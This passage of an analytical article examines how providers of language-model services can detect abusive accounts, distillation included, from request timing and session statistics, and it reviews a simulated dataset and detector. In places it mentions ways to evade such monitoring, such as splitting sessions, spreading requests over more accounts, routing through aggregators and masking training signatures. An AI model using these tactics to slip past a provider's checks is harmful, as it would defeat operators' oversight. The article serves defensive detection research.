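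Other methods keep more of the list. For the packets of streamed answers, McDonald and Bar Or chose a length that fit about 95% of answers and filled the shorter ones with zeros. Lee's shortest session would then become 4 gaps followed by 377 zeros. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) instead divides traffic into time windows and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction. A provider could similarly count an account's requests and tokens in each minute of an hour, which always gives 120 numbers. These counts preserve the order of the minutes but not the order of requests within a minute.

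### What each statistic measures

This example compares two invented sessions with five gaps each. A script's gaps are 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2 and 1.8 seconds, and a person's are 4, 35, 9, 60 and 12 seconds. In the formulas, *x*ᵢ is the *i*th gap and *n* is the number of gaps.

| Statistic | Formula | Script | Person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean, *m* | Σ*x*ᵢ / *n* | 2.0 s | 24 s |
| Standard deviation, *s* | √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − *m*)² / (*n* − 1)) | 0.16 s | 23.4 s |
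| Coefficient of variation | *s* / *m* | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Median (50th percentile) | Middle value after sorting | 2.0 s | 12 s |
| Interquartile range | 75th percentile − 25th percentile | 0.2 s | 26 s |
| Skewness | Σ(*x*ᵢ − *m*)³ / (*n*σ³) | 0 | 0.76 |
| Entropy | −Σ*p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ | 0 bits | 1.52 bits |
| Autocorrelation at lag 1 | Σ(*x*ᵢ − *m*)(*x*ᵢ₊₁ − *m*) / Σ(*x*ᵢ − *m*)² | −0.70 | −0.62 |

The standard deviation here divides by *n* − 1, the usual choice for small samples. The earlier formula for running totals divides by *n*, as does σ in the skewness formula. With five gaps, dividing by *n* − 1 makes the standard deviation 12% larger.

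The mean measures pace and ignores variation, so gaps of 1 and 47 seconds have the same mean as two gaps of 24. The standard deviation measures unevenness in seconds, but it tends to be larger in slow sessions because their gaps are longer. The coefficient of variation corrects for this by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. It is 0 for a fixed schedule, about 1 for requests at random moments, and higher when requests come in bursts. *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems* supports this kind of correction, reporting that busy and quiet parts of a system have very different gaps but that their distributions fall on a single curve after dividing by the average gap. However, the coefficient does not measure pace, so a script that sends a request every second and one that sends a request every hour both score 0.

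The *p*th percentile is the value that *p*% of the gaps do not exceed. Percentiles can describe the typical gap separately from the extremes, but a single percentile doesn't show how long the other gaps are. If the person's 60-second pause had lasted an hour, the median would still be 12 seconds. Skewness is positive when a few pauses are much longer than the rest, as when somebody reads most answers quickly and studies a few. It doesn't measure the pace or the amount of variation.

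To calculate entropy, the detector sorts the gaps into bins, and *p*ₖ is the share that falls into bin *k*. The table uses boundaries at 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 seconds. The script's gaps all fall into one bin and the person's into three. Entropy measures how varied the gaps are but not how far apart they are, so a mix of 2-second and 20-second gaps has the same entropy as a mix of 2-second and one-hour gaps. The result also depends heavily on the choice of bins. If each bin were a tenth of a second wide, every gap in both lists would have its own bin, and both sessions would score 2.32 bits, the maximum for five gaps.

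Of these statistics, only autocorrelation depends on the order of the gaps. The person's short and long pauses alternate, which gives an autocorrelation of −0.62. Sorting the gaps into 4, 9, 12, 35 and 60 seconds, so that they get steadily longer, raises it to 0.34 but leaves the mean at 24 seconds, the standard deviation at 23.4 and every other row unchanged.

Five gaps are far too few to measure this reliably. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (Karsai and Jo, 2024) describes a similar statistic, the memory coefficient, which uses separate means and standard deviations for the earlier gaps and the later gaps in the pairs. It gives −0.77 for the original order and 0.95 for the sorted one. In a long session, the two formulas would give nearly the same answer.

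Autocorrelation at lag 1 compares each gap only with the next one, so it can miss longer patterns. Suppose a script takes a long pause after every 50 requests and otherwise keeps a constant pace. The autocorrelation of its gaps is −0.02 at lag 1, which looks random, but close to 1 at lag 50 in a long record. *Bursty time series analysis for temporal networks* (2019) describes the same limitation in human activity data, where the memory coefficient can be near zero even though burst sizes show more complex dependence.

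### Are bots regular?

Lee writes that the variance of the time between requests is "low for bots, high for humans". The table gives the coefficient of variation for the sample sessions, calculated from Lee's means and standard deviations. Cover traffic consists of requests that an abuser sends to look ordinary.

| Simulated session | Gaps | Coefficient of variation | Highest possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
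| Agent misuse | 17 | 0.17 | 4.1 |
| Data extraction | 22 | 0.24 | 4.7 |
| Bot account | 16 | 0.31 | 4.0 |
| Stolen-key use | 25 | 0.35 | 5.0 |
| Jailbreaking | 4 | 0.38 | 2.0 |
| Cover traffic | 6 | 0.49 | 2.4 |
| Benign | 5 | 0.66 | 2.2 |
| Flooding | 381 | 0.88 | 19.5 |
| Harmful request | 8 | 3.04 | 2.8 |
| Distillation | 27 | 4.04 | 5.2 |

Relative to its mean gap, the bot account varies less (0.67 / 2.15 = 0.31) than the benign session (14.94 / 22.74 = 0.66), as Lee's description suggests, but the distillation session varies the most (15.53 / 3.84 = 4.0). Whether a rule catches the distiller therefore depends on which statistic it uses. A rule that flagged coefficients of variation below 0.5 would catch the bot account and miss the distiller. So would a rule that flagged small standard deviations, because the distiller's is slightly larger than the benign user's. A rule that flagged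 short average gaps would catch both the bot account and the distiller.

A single pause could explain the distiller's score. Twenty-six gaps of 0.8 seconds and one of 83 seconds would give almost exactly the mean and standard deviation in Lee's record. The record doesn't include the individual gaps, so this is only one possibility. If so, removing the long pause would lower the coefficient from 4.0 to 0, and the session would look perfectly mechanical. The median would be 0.8 seconds and the interquartile range 0 with or without the pause.

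Percentiles are robust because a few extreme values hardly move them, while the same values can greatly change the mean, standard deviation and skewness. This robustness is a drawback when the extreme values are the evidence. If a script stops for a minute each time it reaches its quota, the median and interquartile range will not show those pauses.

The last column of the table shows another problem with short sessions. The coefficient cannot exceed the square root of the number of gaps, and it reaches that limit only if all the gaps but one are zero. The benign session could not have scored above 2.2, however erratic the user was. Karsai and Jo discuss the same limit for the burstiness parameter, which is the coefficient on a different scale:

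burstiness = (*s* − *m*) / (*s* + *m*)

It is −1 for a fixed schedule, 0 for random moments and close to 1 for extreme bursts. For a session with *N* requests and a coefficient of variation *c*, they give a version that can reach 1 at any length:

corrected burstiness = (√(*N* + 1) × *c* − √(*N* − 1)) / ((√(*N* + 1) − 2) × *c* + √(*N* − 1))

The correction raises the distillation session from 0.60 to 0.88, close to the maximum, and barely changes the benign one, from −0.21 to −0.19.

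No real session could produce the statistics recorded for the harmful-request session. With eight gaps between requests, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) can be at most 2.83, but the recorded mean and standard deviation give 3.04. Counting the wait before the first request as a ninth gap would raise the limit only to 3. The simulator probably draws the mean and standard deviation separately instead of calculating them from a list of gaps. A detector trained on such records could learn from combinations that never occur in real traffic.

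Chance also strongly affects the statistics of short sessions. Requests sent at random moments have a true coefficient of variation of 1, but a sample of five gaps will often give anything from about 0.5 to 1.2, so the benign session's 0.66 is compatible with purely random timing. With only two gaps, the skewness is always 0. A provider can require a minimum number of requests before it calculates these statistics, but it then has no timing evidence about customers who send only a few.

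### Telling chat bots from people

In *Measurement and Classification of Humans and Bots in Internet Chat* (2008), Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues used entropy to find spam bots in Yahoo!'s public chat rooms. They recorded 1,440 hours of chat in August and November 2007, spent about 100 hours reading the logs, and labelled each user as human, bot or ambiguous. The resulting data included about 343,000 human messages and 87,000 bot messages.

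The study found four main kinds of bot. Periodic bots posted at nearly fixed intervals, such as every 40 seconds. Random bots varied the interval, in some cases picking any delay between 45 and 125 seconds. Responder bots reacted to certain phrases from other users. Replay bots copied messages that people had written elsewhere and posted them on a timer.

The detector looked at 100 messages at a time and used only the gaps between them and their sizes. For each, it calculated the ordinary entropy with 256 bins, and a measure of how hard it is to predict the next value from the ones before it. That measure starts from the conditional entropy:

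conditional entropy = entropy of sequences of *m* values − entropy of sequences of *m* − 1 values

If a bot alternates between short and long messages, the ordinary entropy of its message sizes is 1 bit because half are short and half are long. The conditional entropy is 0 because the size of each message determines the size of the next.

With only 100 messages, most long sequences occur just once. Each then seems to determine what follows, and even random behaviour looks predictable. Gianvecchio and colleagues therefore added a penalty:

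corrected conditional entropy = conditional entropy + share of length-*m* sequences that occur only once × ordinary entropy

They used five bins for this measure and took its lowest value over different lengths *m*. The detector flagged a sample if any of its four scores fell below a cutoff. They set the cutoff at about the 1st percentile of human scores in the training data, so they needed no examples of bots to set it.

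| Samples | Number | Gaps, ordinary entropy | Gaps, corrected conditional | Sizes, ordinary entropy | Sizes, corrected conditional | Any test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Periodic bots | 172 | 172 | 172 | 138 | 128 | 172 |
| Random bots | 177 | 177 | 158 | 41 | 14 | 177 |
| Responder bots | 30 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 30 | 30 |
| Replay bots | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Humans | 1,713 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 11 | 17 |

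The table adds the August and November counts together. (For the random bots' message sizes, the paper's text gives percentages that do not match its own counts.)

The responder bots show how much the order of measurements can matter. The gaps between their messages looked human because people's messages triggered their replies. Ordinary entropy of message sizes caught 8 of the 30 samples, but a measure that takes order into account caught all 30. Gianvecchio and colleagues still needed both measures, because ordinary entropy caught all the random bots' samples from the gaps between messages, while the order-aware measure missed 19.

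A relay resembles a responder bot because its timing comes from real people. But its message lengths also come from real people, so the test that caught the responder bots would probably fail on a relay.

Gianvecchio and colleagues also trained a classifier on the text of the messages. It needed only 25 messages and raised no false alarms on the 1,713 human samples. But after training on the August bots, it caught only 14 of the 51 periodic samples and 1 of the 40 replay samples from November, because many of the bots were new. After training on messages from users the entropy tests had flagged, it caught every bot sample, with one false alarm. The entropy tests could find unfamiliar bots, which the text classifier could then recognise quickly.

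Together, the entropy tests caught all 419 bot samples with a false-positive rate of 1.0%. If 1% of samples came from bots, about half of the flags would be correct at those rates. The method also needs a lot of data. In Lee's sample, only the flooding session has 100 requests, so a provider would have to combine several sessions from most accounts.

The larger difference between chat rooms and model services is whether automation indicates abuse. *Humans and Bots in Internet Chat* (Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues, 2011), the journal version of the study, reports no clearly benign bots. All of them posted spam, pushed users towards their profiles or tried to spread malware, so detecting a bot was enough to detect abuse. That is not enough for a model service, because many of its honest customers are programs.

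### Rolling windows

A detector that looks at one session cannot tell whether an account has changed. Lee therefore adds statistics from the account's recent history. For a session on day *t*, the seven-day window contains every session *s* from the same account with

*t* − 7 < day of *s* ≤ *t*

The detector receives averages, totals, maximums and counts of measurements such as requests, tokens, timing and refusals over this window. Some of Lee's other rolling features, such as those based on safety scores, depend on the text.

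Suppose an account has one session a day with 20 requests, and a thief raises this to 100. On the first day of the theft, the seven-day average rises only to (6 × 20 + 100) / 7 ≈ 31, and it takes a week to reach 100. This delay keeps one busy afternoon from making an honest customer look like a heavy user, but it also gives the thief more time to use the account. Lee includes the current session's count alongside the average, which makes a sudden change easier to see.

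Averages over sessions can also differ greatly from averages over requests. If one session has a single gap of 60 seconds and another has 99 gaps of 1 second, the average of the two session means is 30.5 seconds, while the average over all 100 gaps is 1.6 seconds. Lee's rolling averages give each session equal weight, so a few very short sessions can hide the pace of a long one.

Lee excludes later days so that a detector can't use future data. But the window, as defined, includes all of day *t*, so the statistics for a morning session can include sessions from that evening, which a live detector would not have yet. A seven-day average also discards the order of the days. An account that rises steadily from 10 requests a day to 70 over a week has the same average as one that falls steadily from 70 to 10.

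### A feature set for hidden training

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, designed a much larger set of statistics for a different problem: detecting when someone trains a model on rented graphics chips while pretending to do something else, such as running a finished model. Once a second, the detector reads nine measurements from the chip: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received. It calculates 166 features from these readings for each window of 5 to 60 seconds, without looking at the code, the data or the model.

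| Group | Features | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic statistics for each of the nine measurements | Mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, four percentiles, interquartile range, range, coefficient of variation, skewness, kurtosis (the weight of extreme values) | 117 |
| Autocorrelation of processor use, power and memory | Lags of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds | 15 |
| Combined measurements | Power relative to processor use, total data transferred, and another ratio for processor use | 3 |
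| Signs of training | Trend in memory use, repeating cycles in power | 2 |
| Memory at the start | Absolute and percentage change in the first 30 seconds, time until memory use levels off | 3 |
| Signs of running a finished model | Share of time active, share of time idle, number of changes in processor use | 3 |

These named features add up to 143, and the paper does not list the other 23. Not every feature can be calculated for every window. For example, a lag of 20 seconds needs at least 21 readings, but a 5-second window has only five.

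The detector first uses all the features to decide whether the chip is doing machine learning at all. It then distinguishes training from running a finished model using only features that describe the shape of the activity, such as cycles and autocorrelation. It drops features that describe absolute levels, such as average power and maximum memory use, because they differ between chips and someone hiding a training run can imitate them. A detector of abusive accounts could distinguish levels from shape in the same way. A distiller can lower the number of requests per account by opening more accounts, but this does not by itself change the rhythm of each account's requests.

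Rahman and Tajdari also let simulated evaders respond to the detector over five rounds. One evader reserved memory in advance to hide the rise that normally accompanies training, so Rahman and Tajdari added the three features for memory at the start. Another split 4 seconds of training evenly across two 5-second windows, so that it filled only 40% of each. An overlapping window that began halfway through the first would have contained all 4 seconds, or 80% training. Abusers of a model service could similarly split one session into two by pausing just long enough to exceed a fixed session limit.

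The detector used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. With 30-second windows, it classified 98.2% of windows correctly, with a false-positive rate of 3.1%. It did almost as well with 5-second windows. Logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, reached 89.8% accuracy on the same features, so combinations of statistics provided much of the evidence.

These results do not show how well the same design would work on customers' sessions. A chip produces 270 readings in 30 seconds, but Lee's benign session has only five gaps, so thirteen statistics calculated from those gaps would mostly repeat one another.

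### Storage and privacy

Summaries save space only when sessions are long. Thirteen statistics take up far less space than the flooding session's 381 gaps, but more than the benign session's five. Rahman and Tajdari's features need more space than the original readings because the windows overlap. About 26,500 windows with 166 features each come to 4.4 million numbers, compared with 4.0 million readings.

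The statistics also differ in what a provider has to store while a session is running. Skewness requires the total of the cubed gaps in addition to the three running totals for the standard deviation. Autocorrelation at lag 1 requires a total of the products of neighbouring gaps, plus the first and last gap. Exact percentiles generally require the whole list of gaps, but a count for each bin is enough to estimate them and to calculate entropy.

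Summaries also add little privacy for short sessions. The person in the first example has only five gaps, so the minimum, the three quartiles and the maximum (4, 9, 12, 35 and 60 seconds) are the gaps themselves, and the summary hides only their order. For a session with hundreds of gaps, these five statistics reveal much less. Summaries of gaps also hide the time of day, unless the provider separately stores when each session starts and ends.

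Subtraction can also recover a single day's request count from rolling totals. If an account was inactive seven days ago, today's seven-day total minus yesterday's is the number of requests made today.

### Do full sequences work better?

A summary cannot contain more information about abuse than the list it came from. Anyone who has the list can calculate the summary, so any rule that uses the summary could also start from the list. In the notation of information theory, if *Y* is whether the session is abusive, *X* is the list and *S*(*X*) is the summary,

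*I*(*Y*; *S*(*X*)) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

where *I* is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. The two sides are equal if the summary keeps everything relevant to abuse.

A detector that uses summaries can still be more accurate in practice than one that receives the whole sequence, because the latter has to learn which patterns matter and may not have enough examples to do so. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (Sharma, Saini and Behl, 2026) compares the two approaches, though for encrypted internet traffic in general. The task was to identify the type of service, such as video calls or online games. One classifier used 18 summary statistics of packet sizes. The other was a neural network designed to use the sizes, directions and timing of packets, and it may also have received some summaries.

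The table gives their macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 score over all types of service. One dataset came from a national research network and the other from recordings of apps on a 5G network.

| How the data was divided | Research network, summaries | Research network, neural network | 5G, summaries | 5G, neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.996 | 0.992 |
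| By recording or day | 0.772 | 0.780 | 0.640 | 0.567 |
| By server | 0.566 | 0.588 | 0.711 | 0.637 |

The neural network did slightly better on the research network data and the summaries did better on the 5G data, so neither method has a clear advantage overall. How the data was divided into training and test sets mattered much more. Each 5G recording contained a single app, so with a random division, a classifier could score well by recognising the recording instead of the app. An abuse detector could similarly score well by recognising the account if sessions from one account appear in both the training and test data.

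Pouryousef and colleagues found that the accuracy of identifying a language model from its encrypted traffic depends heavily on which summary statistics are used. They calculated 168 statistics and tried to identify which of ten models was answering. Accuracy was 95.7% with all 168 statistics, 94.2% with only those about bursts (uninterrupted runs of packets in one direction), 66.5% with only those about timing, and 30.2% with only total volume and direction. They attribute the poor result for totals to the lack of information about how the answer was streamed.

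Another test measured how well a classifier could use 22 statistics of the answer's traffic to identify the category of a prompt it had not seen. Accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. For what appears to be the category of adversarial requests, recall was 71% and precision was 66%. If one prompt in a hundred were adversarial, instead of one in six, precision would fall to about 9%.

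Pouryousef and colleagues gave their classifiers summaries, while McDonald and Bar Or gave all of theirs sequences and used them to detect a different target. Neither study therefore measures how much summarising weakens detection.

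## How accurate is a detector trained on session statistics?

Lee trained a detector on session summaries and graded it against three sets of labels. It was nearly perfect against the true labels, which Lee knew only because the traffic was simulated, but it looked mediocre against the labels a provider would have.

A provider willing to publish labelled sessions despite the legal and security risks would still get some labels wrong. Some of the customers it suspended were honest, and its records don't distinguish undetected abusers from ordinary customers. Lee therefore simulated the traffic of an invented company, Five Elements Inc., and released the dataset.

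### How the simulator creates an abuser

The simulator is a structural causal model, which computes each quantity from its causes plus an element of chance. For each campaign, it first draws the purpose and the kind of people behind it. Distillation makes up 30% of campaigns, harmful requests 20%, jailbreaking 15%, flooding 7% and bot accounts 3%. Criminal organisations run 30% of campaigns and states 10%. These draws influence a sophistication score between 0 and 1, which affects almost every quantity computed afterwards.

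A distillation campaign has 12 accounts on average, with a pool of about five internet addresses and eight devices. At a sophistication score of 0.8, the accounts share little of that pool, and their registration dates have a standard deviation of 2.8 days. At a score of 0.4, the accounts reuse addresses and devices three times as much, and the standard deviation rises to 8.4 days. A skilled operator's accounts are therefore harder to link through shared devices but easier to notice as a burst of registrations.

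The simulator then advances one day at a time. It lifts expired restrictions, removes suspended accounts and calculates how much of the campaign's chosen field of knowledge has been covered. Each active distillation account gets an average of three new topics a day until few are left. The simulator generates the account's sessions one after another, and any rate limit or other restriction changes how the account behaves. The campaign succeeds once it has covered 80% of the field and stops once the company has suspended 70% of the campaign's accounts.

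Real campaigns have been much larger, but each account sent fewer requests. In Lee's settings, an account sends 132 requests a day during a 33-day active phase, or about 4,400 in total. Accounts in the three campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February averaged about 670 exchanges each, perhaps partly because the company banned some of them early. Lee's distillers may therefore be unrealistically easy to detect by volume.

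### Three sets of labels

Lee gave every session up to three labels of different quality.

| Labels | Where they come from | Abusive share, training | Abusive share, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | The simulator's own record of which accounts are abusive | 2.77% | 3.22% |
| Investigated | Verdicts that analysts confirm, typically 14 to 90 days later | 0.74% | 0.70% |
| Operational | The company's own suspensions, with delays and added errors | 1.53% | 1.47% |

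The investigated labels contain no false positives, but they miss most of the abuse. The operational labels are wrong for honest accounts that the company suspended, abusive accounts that it never noticed, and accounts whose type of abuse it misidentified. Lee applied these errors to whole accounts, because an analyst who decides that an account is malicious will usually reconsider all its sessions.

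When the company relabels an account for distillation or flooding, it marks every session since the account opened. For types of abuse that can begin innocently, such as jailbreaking, it doesn't change the labels on earlier sessions, because changing them would add information to the training data that nobody had at the time.

Distillation is especially hard to label. Lee assumed that analysts eventually identify only 10% of distillation sessions, with a median delay of 90 days. A typical campaign lasts about 50 days from the first registrations to the end, so many labels arrive after the campaign has ended.

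Lee trained the detector on the operational labels, the only kind a provider has in large numbers, and used the other two kinds only to evaluate it.

### Training

The detector receives the session statistics, the scores computed from text and the network data described earlier, along with seven-day summaries of some of them. Lee left out ready-made flags, such as one for prompts that follow a template, because they nearly reveal the correct label. Lee also dropped sessions before day 40, when the simulated company was still starting up, and after day 320, when many labels had not yet arrived.

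No account appears in both the training and test data, and the training data all predate the test data. But a campaign has about 12 accounts, and some could be in the training data while others are in the test data, so separate users don't imply separate campaigns, as Lee claims they do. The detector could then learn patterns specific to one campaign and score higher because the same patterns recur in the test data. Assigning each campaign entirely to either the training or the test data would prevent this.

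The detector uses gradient-boosted trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an account averaged more than 60 requests per session over the past week, and the answers raise or lower the score. Each later tree is trained to correct the errors that remain. For each session, the detector gives nine probabilities that add up to 1, one for honest use and one for each of eight types of abuse.

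Giving rare classes more weight in training is a common way to stop a detector from ignoring them. Lee began with weights inversely proportional to the size of each class, but worried that honest sessions would then count for too little and false alarms would rise. So Lee raised the weight of honest sessions to match that of the rarest type of abuse, then took the square root of every weight.

In Lee's example, an honest session has a final weight of 12.6 and a distillation session has 5.9. Honest sessions are 98.5% of the data but have 99.1% of the total weight, so distillation has only about half the influence it would have without weighting. For most types of abuse, the adjustment meant to protect honest customers more than cancels the extra weight given to abuse.

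### Nearly perfect or mediocre

The table shows how well the detector separated honest from abusive sessions. The last two columns use the threshold at which the detector flags 1% of the sessions labelled honest.

| Labels used for grading | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC from guessing | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.032 | 99.3% | 76.7% |
| Investigated | 0.994 | 0.609 | 0.007 | 80.1% | 36.0% |
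| Operational | 0.842 | 0.313 | 0.015 | 37.9% | 36.0% |

The detector's scores are the same in all three rows. When it flags an abuser whom the company missed, that counts as a false alarm under the operational labels. Those labels mark 1.47% of test sessions as abusive, while 3.22% are, so they can identify at most 46% of the abuse. Lee concludes that the detector is more accurate than the labels, and that providers who grade detectors against operational labels may greatly underestimate the detectors' accuracy.

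A detector can outperform the labels it learned from if the labeling errors are unrelated to the session statistics. Suppose a company notices half of all abusive sessions, at random. An obviously abusive session then has a 50% chance of being labeled abusive, so the detector learns to score it at about 0.5, while an honest session scores close to 0. The scores for abuse are too low, but abusive sessions still rank above honest ones, and AUPRC depends only on the ranking.

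The abusers a real company misses are probably the ones who best imitate honest customers, so a detector trained on that company's labels would learn to treat that behaviour as honest. Lee's simulator largely leaves out this problem because the delays and errors in its labels depend on the type of abuse, not on how convincing a particular account is. Lee lists this as a simplification, and it may be the main reason the detector learns so well from poor labels.

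The result for the investigated labels suggests that the detector also learned which abuse gets discovered. Analysts confirm about 22% of the abusive sessions in the test data. If these were a random sample of the abuse, a detector that ranked all abuse above all honest use would have an AUPRC of about 0.22. Lee's detector scored 0.609, so it must rank confirmed abuse above other abuse. This could help predict what analysts will confirm, but it would place less noticeable abuse lower in the queue.

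The near-perfect score is also hard to reconcile with Lee's assumption that analysts only ever identify one distillation session in ten because these sessions overlap so much with honest use. The detector catches almost all abuse, including distillation. It may do better than analysts because it can combine more measurements than a person can, but simulated distillers may also be easier to find than real ones. Lee calls the result against perfect labels an optimistic ceiling.

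### Naming the type of abuse

A provider also needs to know what kind of abuse it has found, because a stolen key calls for a different response from a flood of requests. The next table gives results for each type against the perfect labels. AUPRC measures how well the detector ranks sessions of that type above all others. F1 combines the precision and recall of its final decisions:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

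| Type | AUPRC | F1, likeliest class | F1, best thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest use | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.883 | 0.006 | 0.830 |
| Bot accounts | 0.801 | 0.475 | 0.379 |
| Distillation | 0.794 | 0.000 | 0.653 |
| Flooding | 0.661 | 0.616 | 0.513 |
| Stolen-key use | 0.615 | 0.451 | 0.337 |
| Harmful requests | 0.249 | 0.040 | 0.466 |
| Data extraction | 0.135 | 0.073 | 0.184 |
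| Agent misuse | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.042 |
| Macro-F1 | | 0.295 | 0.489 |

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the nine F1 scores, so a rare type of abuse counts as much as honest use. Accuracy would hide the failures, because always answering "honest" would have given 96.8%, close to the 98.3% from choosing the most likely class.

The low scores for agent misuse probably come from the detector confusing it with other kinds of abuse, not with honest use. At the threshold in the earlier table, the detector missed 0.7% of abusive sessions, or about 0.02% of all sessions. In Lee's example of class sizes, agent misuse alone makes up 0.1% of all sessions. If the test data are similar, the detector flags at least three quarters of agent misuse as abuse.

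Distillation has the opposite problem. The detector ranks these sessions well but almost never chooses distillation as the most likely class. Lee attributes this to the rarity of abuse, since more than 98% of the training labels are "honest". The training choices probably contribute too. If the company missed most distillers, even an obvious distillation session usually had an honest label in the training data, and the extra weight on honest sessions lowers its distillation score further. A session that scores 0.08 for distillation may be far more suspicious than one that scores 0.001, but the detector still chooses "honest" because that class scores 0.90.

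Lee therefore gave each class its own threshold, tuned on separate data with operational labels, and compared six ways of choosing between classes. The best one accepts "honest" only if its probability is at least 0.95. Otherwise it chooses the type of abuse whose probability exceeds its threshold by the largest ratio.

Suppose a session scores 0.50 for honest use, 0.40 for flooding and 0.08 for distillation, and the thresholds are 0.30 for flooding and 0.02 for distillation (all invented numbers). The best rule chooses distillation, because the distillation score is four times its threshold and the flooding score is only 1.3 times its threshold. It does so even though honest use is the most likely class and flooding exceeds its threshold by the larger difference, 0.10 compared with 0.06.

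This rule improves detection of the types of abuse that rarely get high probabilities, but somewhat worsens it for the conspicuous ones. It raised the F1 for distillation from 0.000 to 0.653 and lowered the F1 for flooding from 0.616 to 0.513. Distillation needed both parts of the rule. Choosing by ratio but letting honest use compete normally gave an F1 of 0.018, and setting a floor of 0.65 for honest use but choosing the most likely remaining class gave 0.022. For jailbreaking, choosing by ratio was enough to reach 0.826.

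A provider would find it hard to reproduce this comparison. Lee could tell which rule was best because the simulator supplied perfect labels. With operational labels, a different rule might have scored best.

### What the detector relied on

To rank the detector's features by influence, Lee averaged the size of their SHAP values over 200,000 test sessions. A SHAP value estimates how much a feature moves the detector's output for a given session. The most influential feature was the account's average number of requests per session over the past week, followed by domain coverage, which measures how much of a field of knowledge the account has asked about. Registration bursts, shared devices and addresses, and flags for data-centre traffic and the API ranked next, ahead of request timing and the highest safety scores.

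Request volume and timing can be measured without reading the text, but domain coverage and safety scores depend on it. Lee reports no run with content-free features alone, so the AUPRC of 0.993 doesn't establish how well such a detector would perform. SHAP values don't establish this either, because removing a feature with a high SHAP value may not reduce accuracy if another feature carries the same information.

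The detector also receives each account's history of interventions, such as earlier rate limits and periods of closer monitoring. The company already suspected the accounts with many interventions. If those suspicions came from reading prompts, the intervention history indirectly gives the detector information from the text, as the refusals discussed earlier could.

Some of the detector's success probably depends on the network data and the links between accounts. By Lee's definition, the perfect labels mark an abusive account as abusive for its whole life, including the first week or two, when it imitates a casual user. The detector misses so few sessions that, if the test sessions include those days, it must be recognising the accounts by something other than their behaviour, such as shared devices.

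Those signals may be weaker in practice. In a joint advisory on Chinese AI companies' distillation, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) report that distillers send some requests through aggregators that automatically obscure information about the user. The provider then sees the aggregator's connection, which honest customers also use.

Lee also built into the simulator many of the patterns that the detector later found. For example, the simulator assigns new topics to distillation accounts, and domain coverage is the detector's second most important feature. Splitting the data by account and date doesn't remove this circularity, because the same equations produced the training and test data. Lee leaves open how much of the result the circularity explains.

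### An experiment that would isolate the content-free part

A researcher could run a fairer test with the released dataset. The first step would be to train the same detector several times on the same sessions, changing only the features each time.

The first run would use only the number of requests, session length, total tokens, output-to-input ratio, the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between requests, whether requests came through the API, and seven-day summaries of these measurements. It should exclude refusals and intervention histories, because either could carry information from the text. The second run would add network data and links between accounts. The third would use only scores computed from text, and the fourth would use everything.

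Each run should keep whole campaigns together when dividing the data, and report recall separately for each type of abuse at false-positive rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. It should also separate a campaign's quiet early days from its active phase, because a detector that finds distillers only after they have collected most of their data would be of little use, even with a high AUPRC.

Good results from the first run would still depend on Lee's settings, so a second step would change the test data to resemble honest automation. For example, a researcher could replace the gaps in distillation sessions with gaps from honest enterprise accounts, or reduce the number of requests per account to the real average implied by Anthropic's figures. If recall fell sharply, the detector would have learned Lee's guesses about timing and volume rather than behavior that distillers can't avoid.

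Nobody appears to have published either test.

### How rare abuse changes the result

The detector's precision of 77% depends on abuse making up 3.22% of sessions. The next table shows its precision at different base rates, with recall fixed at 99.3% and the false-positive rate at 1%.

| Base rate | Abusive sessions per million | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
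| 3.22% | 32,200 | 31,975 | 9,678 | 77% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,930 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 993 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

If one session in 10,000 is abusive, about 99 of every 100 flags are false, even though the detector catches nearly all the abuse. Raising recall to 100% would add less than one correct flag per million sessions, so only a lower false-positive rate would substantially reduce the share of false flags.

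Lee's results suggest that a lower false-positive rate is possible on the simulated data. With the best thresholds, the F1 score for honest use rounds to 1.000, so the detector confused honest and abusive use in at most about 0.1% of sessions. If all those errors were false alarms, about 9% of flags would be correct at a base rate of 0.01%. The false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000 for half of the flags to be correct.

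A provider would need many honest sessions to confirm such a rate. If a detector raised no false alarms in 10,000 independent sessions, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 sessions without a false alarm. The sample should also include many batch jobs and coding agents, because a sample of casual chats would understate the false-alarm rate.

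False alarms also accumulate for frequent customers. Lee's power user has about five sessions a day, or 150 a month. If each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the month is

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

The false alarms would not be independent, because an honest customer with unusual habits would look unusual every day. They would affect fewer customers than independent alarms would, but each of those customers would set off many. Requiring several alarms before acting would protect a customer whose use was unusual for one afternoon, but not a company that runs the same batch job every night.

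### What an alarm can justify

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful if the response is mild. Let *B* be the harm that a response prevents when the customer is abusive, and *C* the harm that it does when the customer is honest. The response is worthwhile if

precision > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

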